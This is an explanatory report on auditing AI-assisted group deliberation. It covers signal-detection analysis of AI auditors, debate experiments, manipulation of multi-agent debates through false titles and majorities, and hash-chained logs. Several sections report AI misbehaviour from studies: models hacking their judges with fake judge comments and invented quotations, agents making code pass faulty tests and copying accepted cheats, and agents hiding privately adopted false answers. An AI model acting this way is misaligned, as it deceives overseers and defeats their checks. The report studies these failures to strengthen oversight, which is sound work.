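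Without labels, about 60% of the reasons the models gave for false alarms were that they couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. With labels, this reason disappeared, but false alarms still rose with the length of the trace. Some models seem to require proof of each extra statement in a trace and reject the recommendation if they don't find it.

This is the opposite of the result in the study of exam problems described earlier, where the full trace reduced people's false alarms. Those traces contained the actual reasoning, which readers could follow, while these contained only assurances. For the flood panel, it would be safer to give an AI auditor the evidence, labelled with the proposal it concerns, and leave out the drafting agent's description of how carefully it worked.

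### Sensitivity, criterion and the ceiling

Chen, Zheng and colleagues conclude that longer traces made the models more suspicious without making them any worse at telling sound from flawed work. To test such a claim, signal detection theory converts the hit rate *H* and the false alarm rate *F* into two other numbers:

sensitivity: *d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

criterion: *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

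The function *z* turns a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(84%) is about 1 and *z*(16%) is about −1. A higher *d*′ means greater sensitivity. The criterion *c* measures response bias, and a lower value means a stronger tendency to reject.

For example, one of the two human reviewers in the first section had a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 20%, which give a *d*′ of 1.68 and a *c* of 0. The other, more reluctant reviewer had rates of about 52% and 5%, which give the same *d*′ but a *c* of 0.80.

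Hit rates close to 100% are a problem because *z*(100%) is infinite. Researchers usually add half a hit and one judgement to the count to avoid this. In the version without labels, Qwen caught all 57 flawed recommendations at both ends of the scale, so its corrected hit rate is 57.5/58, or 99.1%, and its *z* is 2.38. With 570 judgements and no misses, its *z* would have been 3.13. The corrected *z* therefore depends on the number of judgements as well as the model's ability.

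When the hit rate stays at its maximum, any rise in false alarms lowers both sensitivity (*d*′) and the criterion (*c*). The criterion values that Chen, Zheng and colleagues report for Qwen, −1.29 without a trace and −2.05 with the last trace, imply that its *d*′ fell from about 2.19 to 0.67, which doesn't fit their statement that sensitivity did not collapse. But the fall may not be real. If Qwen had only become more suspicious, *z*(*H*) would have risen from 2.38 to about 3.90, matching the rise in *z*(*F*). Its misses would have gone from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 20,000, a difference too small to detect in 57 judgements.

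The combined figures for all five models look more reassuring, with *d*′ rising from 2.42 without a trace to 2.68 with the last trace, but this rise depends on very few judgements. The models missed about four of 285 flawed recommendations without a trace and none with the last trace. If they had also missed four with the last trace, *d*′ would have fallen to about 1.90.

The rise in false alarms is clear whichever explanation is right, and it is a serious drawback. Chen, Zheng and colleagues calculate that if half of all work is flawed, adding a detailed trace is worthwhile only if a missed error does about 15 times as much harm as a false alarm. If 5% is flawed, and the rates of detection and false alarms stay the same, a missed error must do almost 300 times as much harm. The remedy depends on the cause. A city could correct an overly suspicious auditor by asking it for stronger evidence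 before it rejects a plan, but would need to replace one that had lost the ability to tell good plans from bad ones. An experiment could distinguish between these causes by hiding the errors well enough that the models catch only 70% or 80% of them.

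## Judging from opposing arguments: AI debate experiments

An overseer who gets a warning from an AI auditor still has to decide whether to believe it. One proposal is to have a second AI system argue against the warning. In this method, called debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge who may know less than either picks the winner. In recent experiments, debate made human judges moderately more accurate. But those judges read texts far shorter than a deliberation record, and someone always argued the other side.

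### How debate works

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train AI systems. Two equally capable systems, often copies of the same model, defend different answers over several rounds. A judge reads the exchange and chooses a winner, and one side's gain is the other's loss. They reasoned that a false claim should be harder to defend than to expose when an equally able opponent gains by exposing it. A system trained on many such debates should therefore learn to give true answers.

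The judge doesn't need to understand the whole question. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that writes a large piece of software. Its opponent claims that one function returns a wrong value. The system traces the function step by step, and the opponent disputes a single step, which relies on a software library. The system cites the library's documentation, and the opponent replies that the documentation covers a different version. The judge now only has to look up which version the software uses.

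If an argument splits into two parts at each of 20 levels, it has about a million (2²⁰) smallest steps, but the debaters follow only one path through the levels and the judge checks only the step at the end. Irving and his co-authors proved that a judge with limited computing power can settle very hard problems this way if both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI adviser argues for a single answer, which may be right or wrong. The judge can question the adviser but doesn't hear from an opponent.

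### What the debaters knew

In the early experiments that worked, the debaters had information the judge lacked. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had people debate questions about a story. The judge could see only the passages the debaters quoted, but could ask questions and keep the debate going until one side was convincing. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters. In both studies, judges did better with debate than with consultancy. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) also hid the story from the judge, and found that judges became more accurate after the debaters had trained to win.

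The advantage shrinks when the judge can read the story too. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal take this as a sign that some of the gain came from finding evidence rather than from checking reasoning better. Kenton and others (2024) had mixed results when judges and debaters had the same information.

Researchers treat hidden information as a limitation, because they want debate to work even when the judge can see everything. The flood panel's auditor would normally be missing information, since nobody with other work can read four weeks of messages closely. Two AI systems that had read the messages could argue about the plan and quote the relevant passages. The auditor could then check the quotations against the record and read the messages around them. None of these experiments used a deliberation record, so it's unclear how well this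 would work.

### Human judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people. The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). For each topic, the researchers wrote ten pairs of statements, each pair with one true statement and one false. About half of the judges started with a false general belief about their topic, for example that supersonic aircraft have never existed.

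Each judge chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. In a variant, judges answered a question about a related subtopic after the debate, to see whether what they had learned carried over.

| What the judges read, and whose answer counted | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, individual judges | 41.3% | 57.6% |
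| Debate, individual judges, related question afterwards | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Consultancy, individual judges | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, majority vote of several judges | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, weighted vote of several judges | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gains in the first row and the two voting rows were statistically significant. Consultancy made judges more confident without making them more accurate.

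The increase from 41.3% to 57.6% probably overstates the effect of debate. This group happened to start well below the 50% expected from guessing, so even random changes of mind would have raised its score. Two other groups that also read debates before discussing them improved from 52.0% to 63.0% and from 50.5% to 54.3%. If we weight the three groups by the sizes their percentages imply, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%. A gain of ten points is still useful, but these judges got about four in ten questions wrong.

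In a weighted vote, each judge's vote counts in proportion to their confidence. If two judges choose the first statement with confidence 40 and 45 out of 100, and a third chooses the second with confidence 90, the second statement wins 90 to 85. This can work because confident judges were right more often. Across two of the groups, 61% of all judgments after a debate were correct, compared with 74% of those made with confidence of at least 75.

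Carro and colleagues formed the voting groups afterwards from individual answers, so the groups never met. When judges discussed a debate with each other, their accuracy barely changed (63.0% before and 62.2% after). A city with three auditors could therefore ask each for a separate verdict and a confidence rating, and combine these before the auditors talk.

### When the adviser is wrong

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied judgments about COVID-19, a subject on which people already had strong opinions. They recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views and half with sceptical ones, and used 121 factual claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. Debate raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3 points, to 60.0%. The advantage of debate was clear for judges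 with mainstream views but not statistically significant for sceptical ones.

The consultancy figure averages two different outcomes. The published results imply that judges ended with the right answer in 84% of sessions when the consultant argued for it, but in only 37% when the consultant argued against it. About 61% of the judges in each case started with the right answer, so consultants arguing against it talked many judges out of a correct belief.

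By design, the consultant was wrong about half the time, and a real adviser should do better than that. If the same rates applied, a single adviser would beat debate once it was right more than about 70% of the time:

0.84 × 0.70 + 0.37 × 0.30 ≈ 0.70

So debate is most useful to an overseer who can't assume that the adviser is usually right. That includes an overseer who suspects manipulation.

### AI judges

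A city might want an AI system to judge the debate as well, since it could do so for every decision. Carro and colleagues gave the same task to several older models. These results are from judges that were not told what to believe.

| AI judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
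| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. The larger models had probably learned most of the relevant facts in training, so the debates could provide little new information. A flood panel's discussion could provide more, because no model was trained on it.

Elasky and colleagues tested a form of debate in which one model solved programming and logic problems, a second copy of it acted as critic, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. The judge could see the whole problem, and the critic was free to agree with the solution. Adding the critic improved the judge's macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for right and wrong solutions, by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings and made no measurable difference in the other two.

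In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's opinion without checking it. When there was no critic, one judge, gpt-oss-20B, worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, compared with only 16–31% when there was one. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but a city could test whether its own AI judge checks what a critic says and whether the critic is better at recognising wrong solutions.

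Most of the benefit came from catching more wrong solutions. The hit rate rose by 7 to 10 percentage points in the three successful pairings, while the false alarm rate stayed about the same. By contrast, people who read an AI system's full reasoning in the exam-problem experiment described earlier raised fewer false alarms but caught no more errors. An opponent who points to a particular step may be more useful for finding errors than a longer explanation from the system that made them.

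### When the judge with the right answer gives way

Carro and colleagues also had panels of three or seven AI judges discuss a debate after reading it. They instructed some judges to start from a true general belief and others from a false one, with one more judge on one side than the other. They then counted how often judges in the minority changed their answer.

| Panel | Minority judges who gave up the right answer | Minority judges who gave up the wrong answer |
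|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges, mixed models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges, mixed models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In the uniform panels, judges with the right answer had been more confident than those with the wrong one, but they gave way more often. Mixing the models reversed this pattern, although the reversal was statistically clear only with seven judges. The judges in the mixed panels also had different invented personalities, so the benefit may not come from the models alone. Judges with false beliefs may have kept their answers because they were following their instructions, rather than because they found their own arguments more convincing. These results come from AI panels and don't show that people behave the same way.

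Requiring the uniform three-judge panels to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. The three AI agents on the flood panel could face the same pressure to agree if they all run on one model. The written views suggested earlier would then show whether one of them had started with a different answer.

### Winning without being right

An AI system rewarded during training for convincing a judge may learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses instead of learning to be right. Researchers call this judge hacking. These tests mostly avoid the problem because they use fixed debaters.

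Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on hard mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. They had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress. When the model trained without an opponent, it learned to insert comments written as if they came from the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's evaluations became superficial and shrank from 3,000 words to 500. The model's rewards rose while its accuracy fell.

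The researchers then added a critic, played by the same model. The judge gave eight verdicts on each solution. The solver's reward was the share that accepted the solution, and the critic's was the remaining share. The solver's best accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. The gain was small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak instead of declining. This stability is valuable when there is no answer key, because nobody can tell when training has started to lower accuracy.

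The critic also learned to hack the judge. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, until the researchers set limits of up to 150 words. Kenton and colleagues think debate training without such restrictions probably leads to judge hacking by default. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them even though it had the solution in front of it. An auditor could also fall for an invented quotation from a discussion, but software could check every quotation against the record.

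Wells and colleagues, in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*, describe similar training runs in which solutions improved even though the critic learned to attack correct ones in harsh, emotional language. In debates with a rebuttal, the critic would first agree with the solution, then condemn it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. Training can therefore improve the answers while making the debates a worse guide for an overseer who reads them to decide whether a plan is sound.

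### Arguments with a hidden flaw

Even an honest and capable opponent may be unable to find what is wrong with an argument. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes debates in which people argued about physics questions. The dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. The honest debater knew that the conclusion was false but could say only that any given step had a small chance of being wrong. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated argument problem. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one error, a judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 2% chance of finding the error.

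Their simplest example uses a large number that both debaters know is not prime but can't factor. The dishonest debater claims that the number has no prime factor below some value *X* and none above it, so the number has none. At least one of the two claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which. The judge can face much the same situation when an argument is honest, because a dishonest opponent can always insist that one of its many steps must contain a mistake.

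Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a different form of debate to address this problem. One AI system, the prover, splits its argument into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, gives each claim a probability. The prover then picks a claim whose probability it thinks is too high or too low, and they debate that claim next. The estimator no longer has to locate the flaw. In the factoring example, it can give both claims a probability of 50%. The prover can't show that either figure is wrong without factoring the number, so the argument fails because it needs both claims.

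Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without needing much more computing power. However, some correct arguments also lose. A conclusion that depends on 100 independent claims has a 90% chance of being true if each claim is 99.9% likely, but only a 37% chance if each is 99% likely. An estimator can rarely tell 99% from 99.9%, so the prover has to find a stable argument, meaning one that survives small changes in the probabilities. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in an earlier version's definition of stability.

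Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained two small language models to play these roles, but the models didn't learn to argue truthfully. Guan and Hou argue that even with the right incentives, training doesn't reliably produce the strategies the theory predicts. However, their models had only about one billion parameters and sometimes failed to give a valid probability, so stronger models might do better.

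A deliberation record can contain an obfuscated argument in full without helping anyone find its flaw. For instance, the flood panel's cost estimate might rest on hundreds of assumptions, all recorded. The auditor could apply the idea of stability by asking whether the panel would still prefer the wall if several uncertain figures changed slightly. If a small rise in the price of concrete would reverse the recommendation, the auditor has a good reason to send the plan back, even without finding a mistake.

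### Short debates and long discussions

These experiments give only indirect support for keeping deliberation records. Carro and colleagues put at most about 600 words on the screen for their judges to read, whereas the flood auditor would have to open four weeks of messages and find the few that matter. Debate judges also know that exactly one of two answers is right, but the auditor has a single plan that may have no flaws, one or several.

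The larger difference is that every claim in a debate faces an opponent with a reason to attack it, whereas members of an ordinary panel are trying to agree. The care-home owner raised her objection once, and nobody defended the wall against it or argued her side. An auditor reading that exchange gets much less help than a debate judge does, because no one worked out whether she was right.

The city could add the missing opponent afterwards by having an AI critic that took no part in the discussion read the plan and the record, then write one critique with links to particular messages. Elasky and colleagues found that a single critique gave almost all the benefit of a longer debate, and that later rebuttals rarely changed the verdict. This would make the record more valuable, because the critic would need it to write the critique and the auditor would need it to check the critic's claims.

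### Appointing a dissenter

Alternatively, the city could ask a panel member to play devil's advocate and argue against the majority during the discussion. The record would then contain objections and replies from the start. Psychologists have tested whether a devil's advocate works as well as real disagreement.

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth describes one such experiment in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Each group of four had a member who really disagreed, a member playing devil's advocate, or no dissenter. The researchers kept the arguments the same. According to the study's abstract, quoted in *Is “Devil’s Advocate” a bad way to improve decision making?*, real dissent led to a greater proportion of original thoughts, more consideration of the opposite position and more direct attitude change. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown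 and Rogers (2001) report that the devil's advocate seemed mainly to prompt people to think of further support for their initial view. On the flood panel, a devil's advocate could fill the record with replies to objections, which might reassure the auditor even though nobody had seriously reconsidered the wall.

Roberto (2012) describes an experiment with results more favourable to devil's advocates. Groups had to solve a mystery by combining clues that different members held. Those with a devil's advocate, who was told to question assumptions and probe the others' reasoning, did much better than those without one. This may be compatible with Nemeth's result, because her study looked at how people think about a position they already hold, while the groups in the experiment needed to bring out information. The flood panel needs its members to share what they know and to think carefully about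 the positions they already hold. A devil's advocate might have got the care-home owner to explain where the water comes from, but the wall's supporters could still have dismissed what she said.

Real disagreement also helps when members hold different pieces of information. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues gave 135 three-person groups a hiring decision in which no member could identify the best candidate alone. Groups rarely chose the best candidate when all their members began with the same wrong preference, and disagreement before the discussion improved the decision. If the flood panel's written views showed that all eight members already favoured the wall, the city could invite someone who didn't.

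An AI agent could play devil's advocate with no popularity to lose, but there is little evidence that this would help. In one of Carro and colleagues' experiments, people who had read a debate then discussed it with two AI systems, each assigned to defend one of the statements. Their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which was not a statistically significant increase. The participants had already read both sides, so an AI dissenter might add more to a panel that had heard only one.

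Kenton and colleagues told their critic to confirm correct solutions, but it received more reward for attacking them, and by late in training it rarely conceded. A city should therefore let an AI dissenter agree when it finds nothing wrong, and should not measure its success by how many objections it raises. The record should also state that the role was assigned, so that an auditor doesn't mistake the dissenter's objections for a member's own opinion.

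## Detecting manipulation of the discussion and of the record

Unlike a dissenter whose role appears in the record, manipulators hide what they are doing, so an auditor has to infer it from the signs they leave. In recent experiments, a false title or a coordinated majority led AI systems to accept hazardous advice that they rejected when they saw only the evidence. A full record usually contains signs of such pressure but can rarely prove that anyone intended it. Someone may also alter the record afterwards, and an AI system's stated reasons may leave out what changed its answer.

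### False claims of authority

Suppose the flood panel's cost agent introduces itself as the city's chief flood engineer and calls the pumps unreliable. In *When Debate Amplifies Risk*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how such a claim affects AI agents. They assembled 100 questions whose evidence mixed safe guidance with hazardous advice. Each agent read part of the evidence, stated a position, challenged the others and revised its view. An AI arbiter then read the evidence and the debate and made the decision.

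The researchers kept the question and the full set of evidence the same but changed who argued for the hazardous advice, under what title and in what tone. The table shows how often the arbiter adopted that advice when the whole system ran on a DeepSeek model.

| Debate | Three agents | Five agents | Five agents, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A minority argues for the hazardous advice | 1% | 0% | 0% |
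| An agent with a senior title argues for it | 14% | 86% | 0% |
| Its supporters sound certain and its opponents hedge | 33% | 100% | 0% |
| A majority argues for it | 68% | 100% | 2% |

In one medical case, an agent arguing for a delay in care called itself the clinical policy lead, and the arbiter deferred to it. Three other models were about as easy to sway. They were 78 to 98 percentage points more likely to adopt an agent's position when it claimed a senior title.

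Under the safeguards, the arbiter first decided from the evidence alone. Software then removed names, titles, expressions of certainty and counts of supporters from the arbiter's copy of the debate. The arbiter could change its decision only if the debate had produced new evidence.

Hiding the speakers' identities seems to have only partly protected the arbiter from social pressure. When Mao and colleagues dropped the first decision but kept the masking, a senior title had no effect, but a majority still raised adoption by 16 points. When they dropped the masking instead, a title raised adoption by one point and a majority by four. They did not test masking alone. Simply telling the arbiter to resist peer pressure failed, because 81% of its answers to majority pressure were then in an unusable format.

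In that test, the debaters still saw each other's titles. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, removed labels from what the debaters read, so that an agent could not tell its own earlier answer from another agent's. They measured the gap between how often an agent adopted the other's answer after a disagreement and how often it kept its own. For one Qwen model, removing the labels reduced this gap from 0.608 to 0.024.

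Labels could matter in a mixed group too. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed 12 models a wrong answer that seven other participants all supported. The models switched to it 17.4% of the time when the others were labelled as AI systems, and 11.8% when they were labelled as people. The flood panel's agents might therefore follow each other more readily than they follow the residents. Asking the models to reason before answering removed most of the effects of group labels.

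Newer models may resist better than those Mao and colleagues used, which included GPT-4o from 2024. In *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), more capable models largely kept their positions on moral questions even when the whole group opposed them. The effect of a confident tone is also in doubt. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) tested 23 models and found that they were persuaded by stated reasons but distrusted professed confidence. The arbiter in the earlier test may have been reacting to the opponents' hedging rather than to the confident tone, since the two always occurred together.

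The flood auditor could see in the record what title the cost agent claimed and who changed position after reading it, but would have to check the city's staff list to find out whether the title was real. The city could therefore hide names and titles from whoever makes the final decision and keep them in the record for the auditor.

### One actor behind many participants

In a Sybil attack, one actor poses as many participants. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents, or roughly 88 agents per person. Low and Duys acknowledge that someone could also send several agents to Habermolt to sway the outcome.

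A manipulator may not need many accounts, although more accounts do add pressure. In the 23-model study, one other participant with a wrong answer made models abandon 11.2% of their correct answers to general-knowledge questions, and four made them abandon 22.8%. In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) had ten agents discuss a factual question for 16 rounds. Without an attacker, 0.6% of the agents ended up with a particular false answer. When one of the ten kept asserting it, 44.8% of the others did, and with three attackers the figure was 60.5%.

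The transcripts understated how often the ordinary agents had accepted the false answer. After each round, the researchers asked every ordinary agent for its answer in private. With three attackers, the agents gave the false answer in private after 51.6% of their turns but endorsed it publicly in only 19.7%. One agent, Grace, privately named the wrong city as a painter's birthplace, but in the chat she only remarked on how many participants had heard of the right one. An auditor who counted public endorsements would have missed her change of mind. To detect such changes, the flood panel could ask its AI members for a private answer every week and store it alongside the views they wrote at the start.

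Repeating an answer can sway a model even without a speaker. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, showed six small open models a wrong answer six times and then repeated the question.

| What the model saw before answering again | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| The wrong answer six times, with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The wrong answer from six numbered people | 57.4% |
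| The wrong answer from a panel of six experts | 79.4% |

An auditor who looks only for fake accounts could miss manipulation through a single document that several agents quote. Tracing each claim to its source and counting the independent sources would be better.

A 2025 case shows how hard it can be to confirm a suspicion that participants are fake. An air-quality agency in Southern California received more than 20,000 emails opposing fees on gas heaters, all sent through a company that advertises AI-powered campaigns. According to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, agenda items normally draw a handful of comments. The agency's board rejected the fees seven to five.

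Language patterns and metadata, the technical details attached to each email, made the agency suspicious. Planning Magazine reports that the agency asked roughly 175 senders whether they had written to it. Five replied, three of them said they hadn't, and the agency reached no firm conclusion. With so few replies, the share of false emails could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%, even if the five were a random sample of senders.

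The headline on Government Technology's article overstates the article's evidence. It is unclear how the campaign used AI, and the company says it contacted more than half a million people to get these emails. Agency insiders thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the vote, but a federal prosecutor had also threatened legal action over such rules.

A record can show bursts of messages, similar wording and shared technical details. These clues don't identify the person responsible, and honest people who use the same writing tool may write alike. The flood panel has only eight members, so the city could verify the residents in person and record who operates each agent and which model it runs on. Checking identities before the vote would be much easier than tracing thousands of senders afterwards.

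### Leading questions and rewritten answers

An AI interviewer's questions can sway an answer before the group hears it, as in Low and Duys's example of the parent and the social media ban. The interviewer also decides which answers to store, so the record should contain the questions, the full answers and the stored notes.

Even that record would not show what the parent would have said if the agent had asked something else. To measure how the wording affects answers, the interviewer could assign it at random. Suppose 70 of 100 people support a ban after a question about children's mental health, and 50 of 100 support it after a question about state control. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large. The flood panel has only five residents, too few for such a test, so it would be safer to have a person approve the questions in advance.

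An AI tool can also reverse a person's position. Journalist Rachel Antell typed a statement against the merger of Paramount and Warner Bros. into a campaign website, and its AI produced a letter in favour. In *Before Astroturfing for Paramount, Did This Firm Flack for Flock?* (Antell, 2026), she reports that a spokesperson for the group behind the site admitted to something that "should not have happened" and said the group had strengthened its safeguards. Antell acknowledges that the reversal may have been a coding error.

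*Facing Outraged Residents, Flock Got Help From Group That Uses AI* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the same group was accused of astroturfing, or creating a false appearance of public support, after it helped the camera company Flock win over residents of Knoxville. Anyone who received only the AI's letter would have counted Antell as a supporter of the merger. Comparing the letter with her original text would reveal the reversal, but not whether anyone had intended it.

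### Selective omission

A participant can mislead a group with true statements by leaving out inconvenient facts. Suppose the flood panel's data agent opened both river surveys and reported only the height from the older one. Its messages would look normal, but a log of the files it opened would include the newer survey. If the agent had never looked for a newer survey, the log would contain no evidence of the omission.

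A decision sometimes leaves out a point that was raised in the discussion. In Mao and colleagues' debates, the safer agents tended to raise valid warnings in their opening statements. The arbiter ignored such warnings in 5% of balanced debates and in 98% of those with a hazardous majority. An auditor could compare the opening statements with the decision to find these omissions, and could look for facts the agents lost during the discussion in the same way.

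Most omissions are probably innocent, but a one-sided pattern deserves attention. Suppose that half of the facts in the panel's opening statements favour pumps, and all eight facts missing from the plan favour them. If each fact were equally likely to disappear, independently of the others, the chance of this would be about (1/2)⁸, or 0.4%. That would be good evidence of bias, but the bias could come from the drafting agent's ordinary habits as easily as from a manipulator, so the auditor should look at the agent's instructions next.

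### How cheating spreads

Misconduct can also spread through a group without anyone planning it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied AI agents that exploit flaws in the software that grades their work. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct program would fail. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made its code pass the faulty test.

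When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a file of each member's latest code. Software marked code in the file as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw cheating code marked as accepted, 94% cheated.

The teammates' example doesn't explain the whole increase. The team instructions also stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% of team members cheated in the first round, when the file was still empty. A later experiment gave a better estimate of the example's effect by varying the number of accepted cheats in the file. Cheating rose from 44% with none to 96% with one.

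Catching a cheat did not stop other agents from cheating. When an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents that saw one still cheated. When a line in the file stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. An honest teammate's warning in the chat worked much better before the cheat was accepted. After the same warning, 20% of agents cheated if the example had no label, compared with 82% if the file marked it as accepted.

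To trace such spread, an auditor needs to know what each agent saw. Suppose two agents on the flood panel skip a required check, one on Monday and the other on Wednesday. The auditor can't tell from the order of their messages whether the second agent copied the first. Comparing their work may not help either, because every agent that cheated in Vaid's first experiment wrote its own code. The auditor would need a log of what the second agent had opened before Wednesday.

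Vaid had a list of who saw whose code in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the code of six neighbours. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Without the list, an auditor would know only how many agents had cheated and when.

Even a log of what agents saw can't settle an individual case. If *p*₁ is the rate of cheating among agents that saw an example and *p*₀ the rate among similar agents that didn't, then

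share of the first group's cheating that the example explains = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁

The cheating rate was 96% among agents that saw the example and 44% among those that didn't, so the example probably accounts for about 54% of the cheating in the first group. Nearly half of the agents that saw the example and cheated would probably have cheated anyway.

The effect also depends a lot on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) found a small average effect, with 62.9% of agents cheating beside a silent peer and 66.2% beside one that encouraged it. But two Claude models never cheated, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini nearly always did, so only some models had room to change. One from DeepSeek cheated 78.3% of the time beside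 a silent peer, 98.3% beside an encouraging one and 45.0% beside an honest one.

A shared record can therefore spread the misconduct it helps an auditor trace. One possible fix would be to keep rejected work in the auditor's archive but remove it from the file the agents read. Vaid suggests testing whether this would stop the spread.

### Detecting later changes with linked hashes

All of these checks are reliable only if nobody has changed the record since the discussion. An append-only log is a record that people can add to but not edit, and people can use hashes to detect whether someone has broken that rule. A hash function turns any text into a short code of fixed length. Changing one letter of the text gives a completely different code, and nobody can feasibly find a second text with the same code.

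To link the entries, the software calculates each code from the new message and the previous code:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *m*ᵢ)

Here *m*ᵢ is message number *i*, *H* is the hash function, and ‖ means joining two pieces of text. The chain starts from a fixed value, *h*₀. Suppose the flood panel's log contains three messages, and someone later changes "won't" to "will" in the second. The codes in the table are invented, and real ones are much longer.

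| Message | Original code | Code after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Data agent: "The highest flood was 3.1 metres." | 7c2e | 7c2e |
| 2. Care-home owner: "A higher wall won't stop the water from the drains." | b419 | 05fa |
| 3. Drafting agent: "The plan is ready for a vote." | 3d80 | e6c7 |

The third message is the same as before, but its code is different because it depends on the second. If the auditor wrote down 3d80 on the day of the vote, recalculating the chain would give e6c7 and reveal the change. Removing or reordering messages would also change the final code.

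The protection works only if someone outside the panel holds the code. Otherwise, whoever controls the log could change the message, recalculate every later code and leave a log that looked consistent. A code can't protect messages that came after it, or expose changes made before the auditor received it. The city should therefore send the latest code to the auditor at least once a day. The auditor also needs a full copy of the log, because a mismatched code can't restore the original message.

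DoltHub's *Quorum, Tracking the Reasoning of a Multi-Agent Council* describes a prototype of this kind. Several AI personas work on a question, and the software saves each step of their reasoning with a timestamp and a hash. After each round, it uploads the steps to a public copy. DoltHub, which makes the underlying database, says nobody can quietly rewrite this history, but that is true only once someone outside has downloaded it. The program also doesn't confirm that an upload has worked before continuing, so after a failure the latest steps might exist only on the operator's server.

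Linked hashes protect log entries whether or not they are true. The data agent's outdated figure of 3.1 metres would remain unaltered. A log also cannot show what was never recorded in it, including conversations that took place elsewhere.

### Who may edit or delete

Minutes and summaries need different rules, because people have legitimate reasons to correct them. An article in the trade publication BTW Media discusses this problem at the regional registries that allocate internet addresses, where staff often write the minutes of debates about policies they will later have to carry out. The article recommends that minutes state who drafted them, whether that person spoke at the meeting and who reviewed the text.

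Participants should be able to correct a draft, but any later change of meaning should carry a visible note. The article's example is an unmarked change from "the objection remained" to "the objection was addressed". If an overseer has already relied on the earlier version, someone should tell them about the change.

Someone can hide an objection by summarizing it vaguely in the minutes. For example, a participant might present evidence that a proposal would shift costs from large networks to small operators, and the minutes might reduce this to "some concerns about burden". BTW Media suggests recording the objection, its basis, the response and the outcome, and letting anyone who thinks the minutes misrepresent them attach a short statement. These suggestions are sensible, but the article doesn't test them.

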